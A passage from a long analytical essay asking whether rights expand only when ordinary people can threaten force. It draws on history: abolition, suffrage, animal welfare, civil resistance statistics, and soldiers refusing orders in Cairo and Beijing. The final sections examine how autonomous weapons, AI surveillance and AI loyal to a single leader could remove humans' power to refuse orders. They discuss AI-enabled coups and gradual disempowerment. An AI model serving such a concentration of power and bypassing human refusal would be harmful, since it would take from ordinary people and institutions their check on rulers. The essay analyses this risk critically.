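The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, offer a theory that nearly reverses the coercion claim. They think hostility to outsiders develops in response to threats, much as armour does in some species of water flea. These fleas grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour takes energy and slows them down. Similarly, people readily become hostile where strangers bring violence, disease or competition for scarce food,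 and less so where strangers are mostly people to trade with. Concern for outsiders is therefore a "luxury good", which becomes common and stable only where life is fairly safe and prosperous.

Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that, across cultures, xenophobia tends to go with high levels of infectious disease, and that racism tends to increase in severe economic downturns. They also cite a study in which Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in many societies play a game where one player divides a sum of money with a stranger, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets usually made fairer offers. Most of this evidence is correlational, and poor countries with a lot of disease also differ from rich ones in many other ways. Buchanan and Powell claim only that safety is necessary for wider concern. People also need literacy, a free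 press and someone to argue for it.

A false sense of danger is enough to reverse the effect. As Buchanan and Powell point out, leaders who want to turn people against a minority often compare it to vermin or disease, as Nazi propaganda did with Jews and Rwandan propaganda with Tutsis. Nazi teachers taught the Golden Rule as applying only to "racial comrades".

British abolition fits this theory only partly. Parliament banned the slave trade during the war with Napoleon, but by then victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed most of the danger of invasion. Earlier bills had failed while the country was more frightened. Emancipation is harder to explain, because it followed a depression, riots and two years in which many people expected a revolution.

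The theory does help explain why slave revolts had different effects. In August 1831, a few months before the Jamaican revolt, Nat Turner and his followers killed more than 50 white people in Virginia. The state legislature debated gradual emancipation, rejected it, and passed harsher laws against Black preaching and meetings. White Virginians lived among the people they feared, whereas British voters could sympathize without risk to themselves because they lived thousands of miles from Jamaica.

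The philosopher Philip Kitcher comes closer to the coercion claim. He argues that extreme inequality cannot last because the poor now have "technological possibilities for violent retaliation." Buchanan and Powell reply that the poor themselves suffer most of the harm from the present global order, and that exploited groups often can't make life unpleasant enough for their exploiters to force a change. They add that the fear of terrorism is too uncertain to give rich countries a reason to care about everyone.

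The two theories conflict less if they are about different things, since a threat that wins people better terms may also make a ruler like them less. Need and fear can also have opposite effects during the same war. In June 1941 Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in American defence industries, after the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened a mass march on Washington. Eight months later Roosevelt authorized the army to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and the government imprisoned about 120,000 of them, most of them citizens.

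### Votes for women

Women are half the population, but few have served as soldiers or threatened a government with revolt. The coercion claim's best explanation for women's suffrage is the First World War, when millions of women did the work of absent men. In September 1918 President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate that votes for women were "vitally essential" to winning the war.

The Senate rejected the amendment the next day but passed it the following June, after the war had ended and suffragists had helped to defeat two hostile senators in the November elections. Britain gave women the vote in February 1918, but only from the age of 30 and with a property qualification, which excluded most of the young women who had made the shells. French women had also worked in munitions factories, and the lower house voted to enfranchise them in 1919. The French Senate blocked the measure, largely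 because anticlerical politicians expected women to vote as their priests advised, and women did not get the vote there until 1944. New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway had given women the vote before the war, and Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands did so during or soon after it, although they had stayed neutral.

Statistical studies also link votes for women to party politics. In "Conquered or Granted?" (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski analysed extensions of the vote around the world. Governments tended to extend it to poorer men when they faced unrest, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect, but unrest did little to explain votes for women, which depended more on what parties expected to gain. Dawn Teele argued in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians gave women the vote when elections were competitive and the women's movement was large enough to promise useful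 votes. Sebastian Braun and Michael Kvasnicka found that American states with fewer women per man tended to enfranchise women earlier. A theory based on threats would predict the opposite, since a smaller group is less dangerous. Men may have thought that a few extra voters would take little power from them, or hoped to attract wives.

British suffragettes used force in a campaign of arson and bombing from 1912 until they suspended it in August 1914. Historians disagree about whether it helped women win the vote. Women did not win it during the campaign, but ministers in 1918 may have wanted to avoid the campaign's return.

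Switzerland shows that an armed population may do little for its unarmed members. Swiss men had long served in a citizen militia and kept their rifles at home, and in some cantons they wore a sword or bayonet to the open-air assembly as proof of their right to vote. In 1959 two-thirds of them voted against letting women take part in national elections. In 1971 about two-thirds voted in favour, although the distribution of weapons between men and women had not changed.

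A defender of the view that the spread of weapons drives moral progress could argue that the men who gave women the vote had won their own by force, and that parties would never have competed for votes otherwise. Even if that is true, parties and campaigners determined when women got the vote.

### Children, disabled people and gay people

Young children cannot fight, strike or vote, yet they have gained legal protections. In 1833, the year it voted to free the slaves, Britain's Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. Sweden banned parents from hitting their children in 1979, and dozens of countries have since done the same. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimate that child labour fell from 246 million children in 2000 to 138 million in 2024, while the world's population grew.

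Children did have allies who could vote. The economist Grant Miller found in 2008 that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent after American states gave women the vote, as politicians competed for the new voters by spending more on public health. Another explanation that doesn't depend on weapons is that parents and employers gain more from schooling as skilled work becomes more valuable.

The coercion claim better explains the gains of some disabled people, since governments have often provided for wounded soldiers first. The United States began a programme to retrain disabled veterans in 1918 and extended retraining to disabled civilians in 1920. The claim explains less about the gains of people with severe intellectual disabilities, who had no such bargaining power. American public schools excluded about a million disabled children until parents went to court and Congress passed a law in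 1975 requiring states to educate them. Buchanan and Powell note that many countries, even when budgets are tight, keep spending heavily on people who can neither threaten others nor contribute much to the economy.

People who depend entirely on kindness can lose their protection quickly. Hitler dated his authorization to kill disabled patients 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, and Nazi doctors and officials murdered more than 200,000 of them by the end of the war. This fits the theory that concern narrows in wartime, and the coercion claim would also predict it.

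Gay people had little more military leverage than disabled people did. England and Wales legalized sex between men in private in 1967, ten years after a government committee recommended it and before Britain had a mass gay movement. In the United States, the 1969 riot against police at the Stonewall Inn in New York helped start such a movement, but the largest change in opinion came decades later. Figueroa and Fouka cite research showing that the share of Americans who approved of same-sex relations rose from 20 per cent in 1990 to 60 per cent in 2020. Gay Americans could not serve openly in the military until 2011, after much of that rise, so military service can hardly have caused it. A likelier reason is that gay people are born into every kind of family, so as more of them came out, more voters learned that someone they loved was gay.

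### Animals

Animals are the clearest case of a group that can neither threaten nor bargain, much like Hume's weak creatures. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and two years later campaigners founded what is now the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Britain had no similar society for children until about sixty years after that. Buchanan and Powell find the case especially encouraging because all the pressure came from outside the oppressed group. Campaigners used pictures of suffering, as abolitionists had used drawings of slave ships. Many countries now ban blood sports, and some restrict experiments on great apes. Kitcher tries to fit animals into his theory by saying that domestication made them members of an expanded cooperative society, but hens get no benefit that depends on their cooperation.

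Animals are least protected where protecting them would cost the most. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A 2023 study by Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that people killed between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish in 2019, several times as many as in 1990. Buchanan and Powell cite the American Humane Slaughter Act as evidence of growing concern, but the US government does not apply the act to poultry, and chickens make up more than 90% of the land animals that Americans slaughter.

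Voters do sometimes accept higher prices to protect animals. In 2018 Californians approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, although they could expect to pay more for their food. The European Union has banned the barest battery cages for hens since 2012. These laws are counterexamples to the strict form of the moderate version, in which no one gains anything without being dangerous themselves. But they only improve how farmers keep animals, and still allow farmers to kill them. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear case of a country making a very large and lasting sacrifice for outsiders. The people who demanded it thought their own nation's soul was at stake, which few voters believe about the treatment of chickens.

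## How refusal to obey limits rulers

People without weapons can bring down a ruler if those who carry weapons for him stop obeying. Their refusal, which is neither an argument about justice nor a threat of violence, bears on the coercion claim because it can deprive a ruler of his army without arming anyone else.

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1548, Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people obey one man who has only two eyes and two hands. He answered that the tyrant's spies and soldiers are themselves his subjects, so he has only the power his subjects give him. La Boétie told them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," and argued that they could do this by withdrawing their support, without attacking the tyrant.

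La Boétie also explained why people keep serving. Many have never known anything else, and others profit from it. In his account, five or six men advise the tyrant, 600 profit under them, 6,000 profit under the 600, and so on until a large part of the country has some stake in the tyranny. This makes his advice to stop serving harder to follow than it sounds, because anyone who does may lose his living, and the 6,000 have reason to punish him.

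Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". By opinion he meant the belief that a government is useful and that its claims to power and property are rightful. He thought fear was secondary, since a tyrant can overpower few people by himself and frightens the rest only if others will act for him. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

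That example shows how little Hume's principle may protect most people. The sultan needed the good opinion of thousands of soldiers, and the peasants' opinion mattered much less. Every ruler depends on somebody's obedience, but ordinary people benefit from this only if the ruler depends on them or on people who care what happens to them.

In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt used "power" for what people have when they act together and "violence" for what they do with implements. A government that has lost its power may still have weapons, but they are useless once soldiers and police stop obeying orders. She thought only robot soldiers could remove this limit. She did not think unarmed people always win, and wrote that Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin or Hitler.

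The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into practical advice in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which lists 198 methods, from symbolic protests to strikes and boycotts. He thought they could change an opponent's mind or persuade him that making a concession was better than fighting. They could also leave him unable to govern, even if he kept all his weapons, because too many people had stopped working for him. Sharp called this nonviolent coercion.

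### Why refusal is hard to predict

Soldiers deciding whether to refuse orders face the same problem as villagers deciding whether to revolt. A soldier who refuses alone will probably go to prison or die, but he is fairly safe if his whole regiment refuses with him.

Suppose the ruler with 100 men orders them to fire on a crowd. One man will refuse whatever happens. A second will refuse once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the hundredth. The first refusal then sets off all the rest, leaving the ruler without an army. But if the second man waits for two others to refuse instead of one, nobody follows the first man, and the other 99 fire. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to show how two nearly identical crowds could behave in opposite ways.

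La Boétie noticed part of the problem when he wrote that people who love liberty under a tyrant achieve little because they cannot speak freely and don't know one another. A large protest gives soldiers some of the information they lack. *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy*, a Truthdig article by researchers who studied thousands of groups that supported autocratic governments, reports that such groups are more likely to stop complying when they have close social ties to the opposition. In Serbia in 2000, student activists and opposition leaders spent ten days quietly meeting with police and army commanders, promising them safety if President Slobodan Milošević fell. When the main protest came, almost every unit stood aside.

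### What happened to 323 campaigns

The best-known evidence is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. The study leaves out movements for social reform, such as the American civil rights movement, so it is better evidence about how governments fall than about moral progress.

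They took the violent campaigns mainly from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. For the nonviolent ones, they searched the literature on protest and then asked experts which cases they had missed. A campaign counted as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence, and as successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and visibly contributed to the result. By these standards, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

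Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones partly because more people will join them. Soldiers and officials also have less to fear from joining people who are not trying to kill them, and a government that shoots unarmed people may lose supporters at home and abroad.

Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections by security forces, meaning large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders, made a nonviolent campaign 46 times likelier to succeed. That figure is a ratio of odds. If a campaign had one chance in three of succeeding without defections (odds of 1 to 2), defections would raise its odds to 23 to 1, or a chance of about 96 per cent. The effect was very large, but the estimate relies on only 94 campaigns, so its exact size means little. Among violent campaigns, defections had no clear effect, but support from a foreign state nearly tripled the odds of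 success.

Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but they found only weak evidence for this. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, but across all campaigns nonviolence had no statistically significant effect on defections. Nearly half of the nonviolent successes therefore happened without a mass defection of soldiers or police. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, for example, civilians and officials withdrew their support while the security forces did not formally defect.

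These figures could understate or overstate the importance of soldiers. A ruler who expects his troops to refuse may resign without giving the order, and nobody would record a defection. But soldiers may also desert a ruler because he is already losing. The data contain one observation per campaign, from the year it peaked, so they cannot show whether soldiers deserted before or after the ruler began to lose.

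### Objections to the count

Protest movements that the police break up in the first week leave few records, so a list of campaigns can miss them. Stephan and Chenoweth call these missing failures the major limitation of their study. But their list would have to be missing about 104 failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns it includes to bring the nonviolent success rate down from 53 per cent to the violent rate of 26 per cent. The violent list is also missing failures, since it only counts campaigns with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and a guerrilla band that the army wiped out early would not have reached that number.

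Classifying the campaigns is probably a more serious problem. Many protesters carry no guns but throw stones, burn buildings or fight the police. Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that researchers had neglected this unarmed violence. After adding omitted cases and campaigns from the nineteenth century, he put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48 per cent. That is not far below the original figure, but some of the success credited to nonviolence may be due to unarmed crowds that used violence. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Christoph Dworschak showing that recoding even a few campaigns can change which method appears to work better.

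Unarmed crowds may also tend to win where the government was about to collapse anyway. Persuasion's *Protests Are Not Emotional Support Groups* (2026) gives the example of Georgia's president Eduard Shevardnadze, who could not pay his police and fell in 2003. Chenoweth (2020) argues in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that nonviolent campaigns still do better than violent ones after allowing for the type of government, its military capacity and its use of repression. Chenoweth adds that observers tend to discover a regime's weakness only after it has fallen. That is true, but broad measures of military capacity would not show whether a government could pay its police.

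### Falling success since 2010

Chenoweth's later figures, for 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019, show nearly the same gap, with 51 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones succeeding. But the nonviolent success rate fell from about 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010, while the rate for armed campaigns fell to 8 per cent. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy, a narrower category, have failed since 2010.

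Dahl and colleagues tested whether the change could be due to chance. They studied campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants between 1900 and 2019, and let the estimated effect of protest vary over time. Mass protest made a transition to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. For most of the twentieth century it helped remove autocrats, but democracy did not usually follow. In Ethiopia in 1974, for instance, strikes and protests helped bring down Emperor Haile Selassie, and a military dictatorship replaced him. After about 2010, Dahl and colleagues could no longer detect an effect even on whether the ruler lost office.

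Nobody has convincingly explained why nonviolent movements have become less successful. Chenoweth blames too much reliance on marches instead of strikes, and smaller movements. On average, movements drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Dahl and colleagues found that changes in the movements and in repression did not match the rise and fall in success, though they measured both crudely.

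The data stop in 2019, but soldiers have refused orders since. In *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday between 1980 and 2011*, Rudolfsen and Dahl mention Bangladesh, where student protests drove out Sheikh Hasina in 2024, and Madagascar, where President Andry Rajoelina fled in October 2025. Bangladesh's army decided not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and an elite unit in Madagascar joined the protesters.

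### Cairo and Beijing

On 25 January 2011, eleven days after protesters drove out Tunisia's dictator, tens of thousands of Egyptians marched against President Hosni Mubarak. On 28 January much larger crowds fought the riot police and burned police stations and the ruling party's headquarters. By evening the police had abandoned much of Cairo, and Mubarak sent in the army. People climbed onto the tanks and chanted that the army and the people were "one hand". On 31 January the army said it would not use force against the people, whose demands it called legitimate.

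The army also did little to protect the protesters. On 2 February Mubarak's supporters charged into Tahrir Square, some on horses and camels, and soldiers mostly stood by while the protesters fought back with stones. Strikes spread the following week. On 10 February the senior generals met without Mubarak, and the next day he resigned and left them in charge. An official inquiry counted at least 846 dead and held the police responsible for most of the killing.

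Most of the Egyptian soldiers facing the protesters in 2011 were conscripts, and many might have refused to shoot people so much like their own families. But most of the riot police were conscripts too, and they had attacked the crowds for days. The generals also had their own reasons to abandon Mubarak. They owned businesses, did not want his son to succeed him, and received $1.3 billion a year from the United States. The defence minister later testified that nobody had ordered the army to fire, so the soldiers may never have had to decide whether to disobey such an order.

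It also applied only to that crowd. In October 2011 soldiers shot and ran over protesters in Cairo, most of them from Egypt's Christian minority, and killed more than 20. In August 2013, after the army had overthrown the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, security forces killed at least 817 of his supporters in a single day.

The Chinese government's first attempt to clear Beijing in 1989 failed much as Mubarak's did. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks when the government declared martial law on 20 May. Residents surrounded the army's trucks, fed the soldiers and argued with them, and the troops withdrew. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

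China's leaders then planned for further refusals. They replaced Xu and assembled as many as 200,000 soldiers from across the country. Officers kept the men in camps outside the city and taught them that they were facing a counter-revolutionary rebellion. On the night of 3 June the troops returned with orders to reach the square no matter what. Xu's old army did much of the killing on the western approach. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

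This happened even though the 38th had local ties. Its base was only about 140 kilometres from Beijing, and it had given some of the city's students military training. Xu was like the first man in the example of the 100 soldiers, but too few others followed him. Another army stalled among the crowds on the morning of 4 June, but by then the government had more units than it needed. Egypt's generals could drop Mubarak and keep their own positions, but in China Deng Xiaoping himself chaired the body that commanded the army, and the party leaders who opposed using force had already lost.

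### Soldiers with no ties to the crowd

Unarmed campaigns defeated governments about twice as often as armed ones, which might seem to refute the coercion claim. A defender can reply that guns still settled the outcome, because protesters won when the soldiers holding the guns stopped obeying. This reply fits Egypt, and probably many other cases, but it helps the claim less than it seems to, because weapons had not spread to ordinary Egyptians. They were protected because Mubarak needed a great many people to use his weapons. That dependence is closer to what Andreski's military participation ratio describes than to widespread civilian gun ownership.

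The two views predict different results when a ruler uses troops from outside, who have no ties to the crowd. If unarmed campaigns win by changing soldiers' loyalties, they should usually lose to such troops. If they win by stopping work, withholding taxes and turning foreign opinion against the ruler, they should still have a reasonable chance as long as he needs the protesters' labour or outside support.

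Rulers have often acted as if the first prediction were right. La Boétie cites Xenophon's remark that bad kings hire foreign soldiers because they are afraid to arm people they have wronged. The mamluks in Hume's example began as slaves whom Egypt's rulers bought abroad as boys. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they police, so that resentment makes them more willing to be brutal.

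Bahrain's monarchy did something similar. Most Bahrainis are Shia Muslims, but the security forces are mainly Sunni and include many recruits from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. According to The Connector's *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance* (2026), more than 6 per cent of the population joined the protests in 2011. That is well above the 3.5 per cent that many activists think guarantees success, but the security forces crushed the protests after Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent reinforcements. Oil money also made the government less vulnerable to strikes, so both views can explain why the protests failed.

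In Syria the same year, thousands of soldiers deserted, many of them conscripts from the Sunni majority. Bashar al-Assad relied on units whose officers came largely from his own Alawite minority, and those units kept fighting. The desertions were not enough to stop him because the most loyal units had the best weapons, and the uprising became a civil war.

Soldiers from outside a community sometimes refuse to act against it. In April 1930, after British forces had killed protesters in Peshawar, in what is now Pakistan, officers ordered Hindu soldiers of the Royal Garhwal Rifles to move against a largely Muslim crowd, and two platoons refused. The soldiers differed from the crowd in religion and language, but both groups were Indians under British rule, which may have mattered more to the soldiers.

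Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge in a footnote that their argument may depend on the social distance between a movement and its opponents. Their East Timor case suggests how a movement can reduce that distance. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and had destroyed most of the armed resistance by 1980, in a war that killed nearly a third of the population. On 12 November 1991 a British film-maker recorded Indonesian troops as they fired on an unarmed funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and killed more than 200 people.

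The Timorese had little hope of winning over those soldiers, so they looked for other people the Indonesian government depended on. They learned Indonesian, joined forces with Indonesian opponents of the dictator, Suharto, and protested in Jakarta. In 1994, 29 demonstrators climbed into the grounds of the American embassy there and stayed for twelve days. American campaigners persuaded Congress to cut off funds for training Indonesian officers. After Suharto fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and nearly 80 per cent of voters chose independence.

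This supports the view that an unarmed movement can succeed without winning over the soldiers it faces. But militias backed by the Indonesian army responded to the vote by burning much of the country. The Timorese leader, Xanana Gusmão, kept his remaining guerrillas in their camps to avoid a civil war, and it took an Australian-led military force to restore order.

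## What automated force would change

The fourth premise of the coercion claim is that AI will take leverage away from most people. The usual argument is that machines will replace soldiers in wars, and then police and troops at home, while surveillance software finds opponents before they can organize. Rulers who doubted their own soldiers have often hired foreigners with few ties to the crowds they had to control, and machines have no such ties.

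Each change would take a different kind of leverage away from people. If the army no longer needs them, they can't ask for the vote in return for serving. Robot police and early arrests make a revolt less likely to succeed. Once machines carry out most orders, few people are left who could refuse one. The changes could come separately, since a country might fight its wars with drones and still police its cities with officers who grew up there.

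### 5,000 against 1,000

In the earlier example, a ruler with 100 musketeers faced 1,000 commoners with muskets and lost if more than 100 commoners fought. If each of his men directed 50 machines, each worth one fighter, the machines would outnumber the commoners 5,000 to 1,000, and he would win even if every commoner revolted.

The ruler also wins with few losses. Under Lanchester's rule, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so 5,000 machines would defeat 1,000 equally good fighters and lose only about 100. None of the ruler's soldiers die, so no soldier's family turns against him. In Acemoglu's model of the vote, this lowers κ, the cost of repression, and the rich have little reason to share power even when κ is fairly high.

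The ruler also needs fewer loyal men. When his men were armoured horsemen worth 15 commoners each, he needed 67 of his 100 men to beat the population, so a mutiny by 34 would have left him with too few. If each man has 50 machines, 21 men are enough, and the other 79 can refuse to fight without changing the result. If one man could direct all the machines, the ruler would need only that man, or could direct them himself.

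*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways that human soldiers and police protect everyone else. A government can't badly mistreat the part of the population that its soldiers come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and officials can also decide for themselves which orders to carry out. Automation weakens both protections, even if nobody introduces it for that purpose.

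The numbers in the example hold only if one man can direct 50 machines and each machine is as good as a fighter. Armies have made some progress towards both, mostly because they were short of men.

### Machines in war

In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade captured Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. A June 2026 essay in the magazine Palladium describes the attack. Soldiers remotely piloted ground vehicles with machine guns, drones carrying grenades and rifles, and drones that exploded on impact. They also used the machines to clear mines and set up a defensive perimeter.

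The Lyptsi attack kept soldiers out of danger, but it still needed them to pilot the machines, and any of them could have refused. Remote control also limits how many machines one person can use, so the attack probably involved much closer to one machine per soldier than to 50.

Palladium attributes Ukraine's use of robots to a shortage of people. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population, so even a poor robot may be worth buying if it saves a Ukrainian soldier. Russia can get men more easily than advanced electronics, so it has less reason to replace them with robots. A democracy defending itself can therefore take the first step towards automated force before a dictatorship does.

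Jamming gives both sides a reason to automate drones further. A drone that needs a radio link is useless once the enemy blocks the signal. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which limits their range and mobility. The other solution is to let the drone finish its mission without an operator.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone that seems to have been under AI control killed three people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported the strike in August, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises the evidence. Operators had sent the drone to the station, where its software was supposed to choose a target itself, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin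 and Roman Karpii.

Much of the evidence comes from other drones that Ukrainians recovered. These contained small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, and had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove much, because a drone could be following a programmed route. The stronger evidence is unencrypted code listing the kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. In many earlier drones, an operator chose the target and the software only steered the last stretch.

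The label "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's (2026) *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* needs some qualification, because people chose the gas station and decided that propane tanks were worth attacking. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst who studies Russian military AI, says that such technology does not make every stage of an operation autonomous, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. But the drone fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, since it selected its target after launch. If it had no radio link, nobody could have called it off when people ran past.

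Even when people formally approve each attack, they can also lose any real chance to refuse. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that software that recommends targets has so far been deadlier for civilians than autonomous weapons. In Gaza, an Israeli system called Lavender reportedly marked some 37,000 people as potential targets. One intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He could have rejected any of them, but 20 seconds gave him little basis for doing so, whereas a soldier facing a crowd can at least see whom he is about to shoot.

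Several governments want to use more of these weapons. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress in April 2026 that the military would soon have a command for autonomous warfare (Common Dreams, *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*). China has developed packs of robot dogs that carry rifles. In November the Financial Times reported that an American start-up was in talks to supply Israel's army with up to 1,000 humanoid robots for use in Gaza's tunnels, possibly for combat (Common Dreams, *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*).

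### Machines at home

CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* notes that the same weapons could be used in border control and ordinary policing. A drone that can find a propane tank is still far from being able to make an arrest or tell a rioter from a bystander, but a ruler who only wants to clear a square doesn't need it to tell them apart.

So far, the known cases involve remote control. In 2016 police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted two remote-controlled guns above the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank, which soldiers could use to fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. An operator watching a screen is safer than an officer or soldier in the street and less likely to recognise a relative, but he can still refuse to fire. The treaty governments have been discussing in Geneva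 would cover only armed conflict, so police could still use weapons it banned for soldiers.

Robots would probably not have saved Hosni Mubarak in 2011, because his generals would have commanded them, and the generals wanted him gone. Machines protect a ruler from his own army only if he can give them orders without going through its officers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes this danger of AI loyal to one leader. Armies might resist such a design if they noticed it, since it would leave their commanders with no forces to command.

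AI surveillance is already much more widespread than robot policing. The Carnegie Endowment counted at least 75 of 176 countries using it by 2019, according to *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a LessWrong post. Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Software lets far fewer people search faces, messages and payments.

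The Stasi knew a great deal about the East German opposition in 1989, but the government fell anyway because its leaders were not prepared to order a massacre and the Soviet Union would not carry one out for them. Finding opponents early helps a ruler most when they are few enough to arrest. Once hundreds of thousands are protesting, the ruler needs people or machines to use force.

### Facial recognition in China

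*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), provides the best evidence on whether such surveillance works. They collected 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. They then searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts and found about 28,000 between security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

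When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, officials' purchases of AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy AI where they expect protests. Places with more AI could therefore have more protests even if the AI reduced them.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They started with 18 measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and selected the conditions that best predicted local unrest when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They could then test whether weather that favoured protest had less effect on unrest where the police already had more AI.

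Protest-friendly weather increased unrest less where police had more AI. With an average amount of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. One standard deviation more AI reduced that effect by 0.23, or about a quarter. Beraja and colleagues say that AI bought together with high-resolution cameras cut the effect in half, though their estimates imply a reduction of more than 60 per cent. Cameras without the software had no clear effect. Nor did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run local government.

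This is a careful study, but the effect may be smaller than it sounds. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more AI went with a fall in unrest of less than 0.01 standard deviations. The police seem to have prevented flare-ups without much reducing the usual level of discontent. The basic estimate is also only borderline statistically significant, although it becomes clearer after adjusting for population. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each place wasn't random. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

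Their findings about staff are more directly relevant to refusal. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is roughly what the automation argument predicts, on a small scale. Repression also helped to pay for the next generation of the technology, because within two years of their first contract from a place with recent unrest, companies were producing about 49 per cent more software, some of it for ordinary customers.

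### Crews and suppliers

A common objection is that robots still need people. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that the US Air Force needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and fewer than 100 for a piloted F-16 mission. An air force with more drones could therefore need more people, any of whom might refuse to work.

A ruler loses a soldier's force as soon as the soldier refuses to fight, but his machines keep working for a while after their mechanics stop work. Suppose the ruler's 5,000 machines need one mechanic for every ten, so he depends on 500 mechanics as well as his 100 men. If all 500 stop work and a tenth of the remaining machines break down each week, he still has more than 1,000 machines after 15 weeks. He can use that time to hire other mechanics or threaten the ones he has.

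Mechanics know less than soldiers about what they are helping to do. Someone who replaces a rotor may never find out where the drone went. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that automated forces will still need supplies, maintenance and organization, but that the political question is whether enough people remain whose refusal could stop a government. The objection that automated forces still depend on people is strong at present, when drones are fragile and need a lot of attention. It would weaken as machines took over repairs and transport.

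Palladium instead concludes from the need for suppliers that power will pass to the companies that make the machines. Project Maven, the American military's system for finding targets, began as a $70 million contract, of which Google's share was $9 million. It grew into a $1.5 billion programme, with nearly $800 million going to the software company Palantir. Such software is hard to replace without its developers. During the 2026 war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and each drone ended up costing twice as much.

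Companies can refuse service as well as raise their prices. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for a drone attack on Russia's fleet. One businessman could obstruct an attack, which would once have taken a mutiny. Whether that power protects ordinary people depends on what he wants, and they have even less influence over him than over their own sons in the army.

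The evidence for this view comes mostly from the United States and Ukraine, where companies can bargain with the government and sometimes win. In China, the Communist Party can detain an executive who displeases it. A government that badly needs a company's machines can also take over the company, as long as enough of the engineers keep working.

### Holding a hostile country

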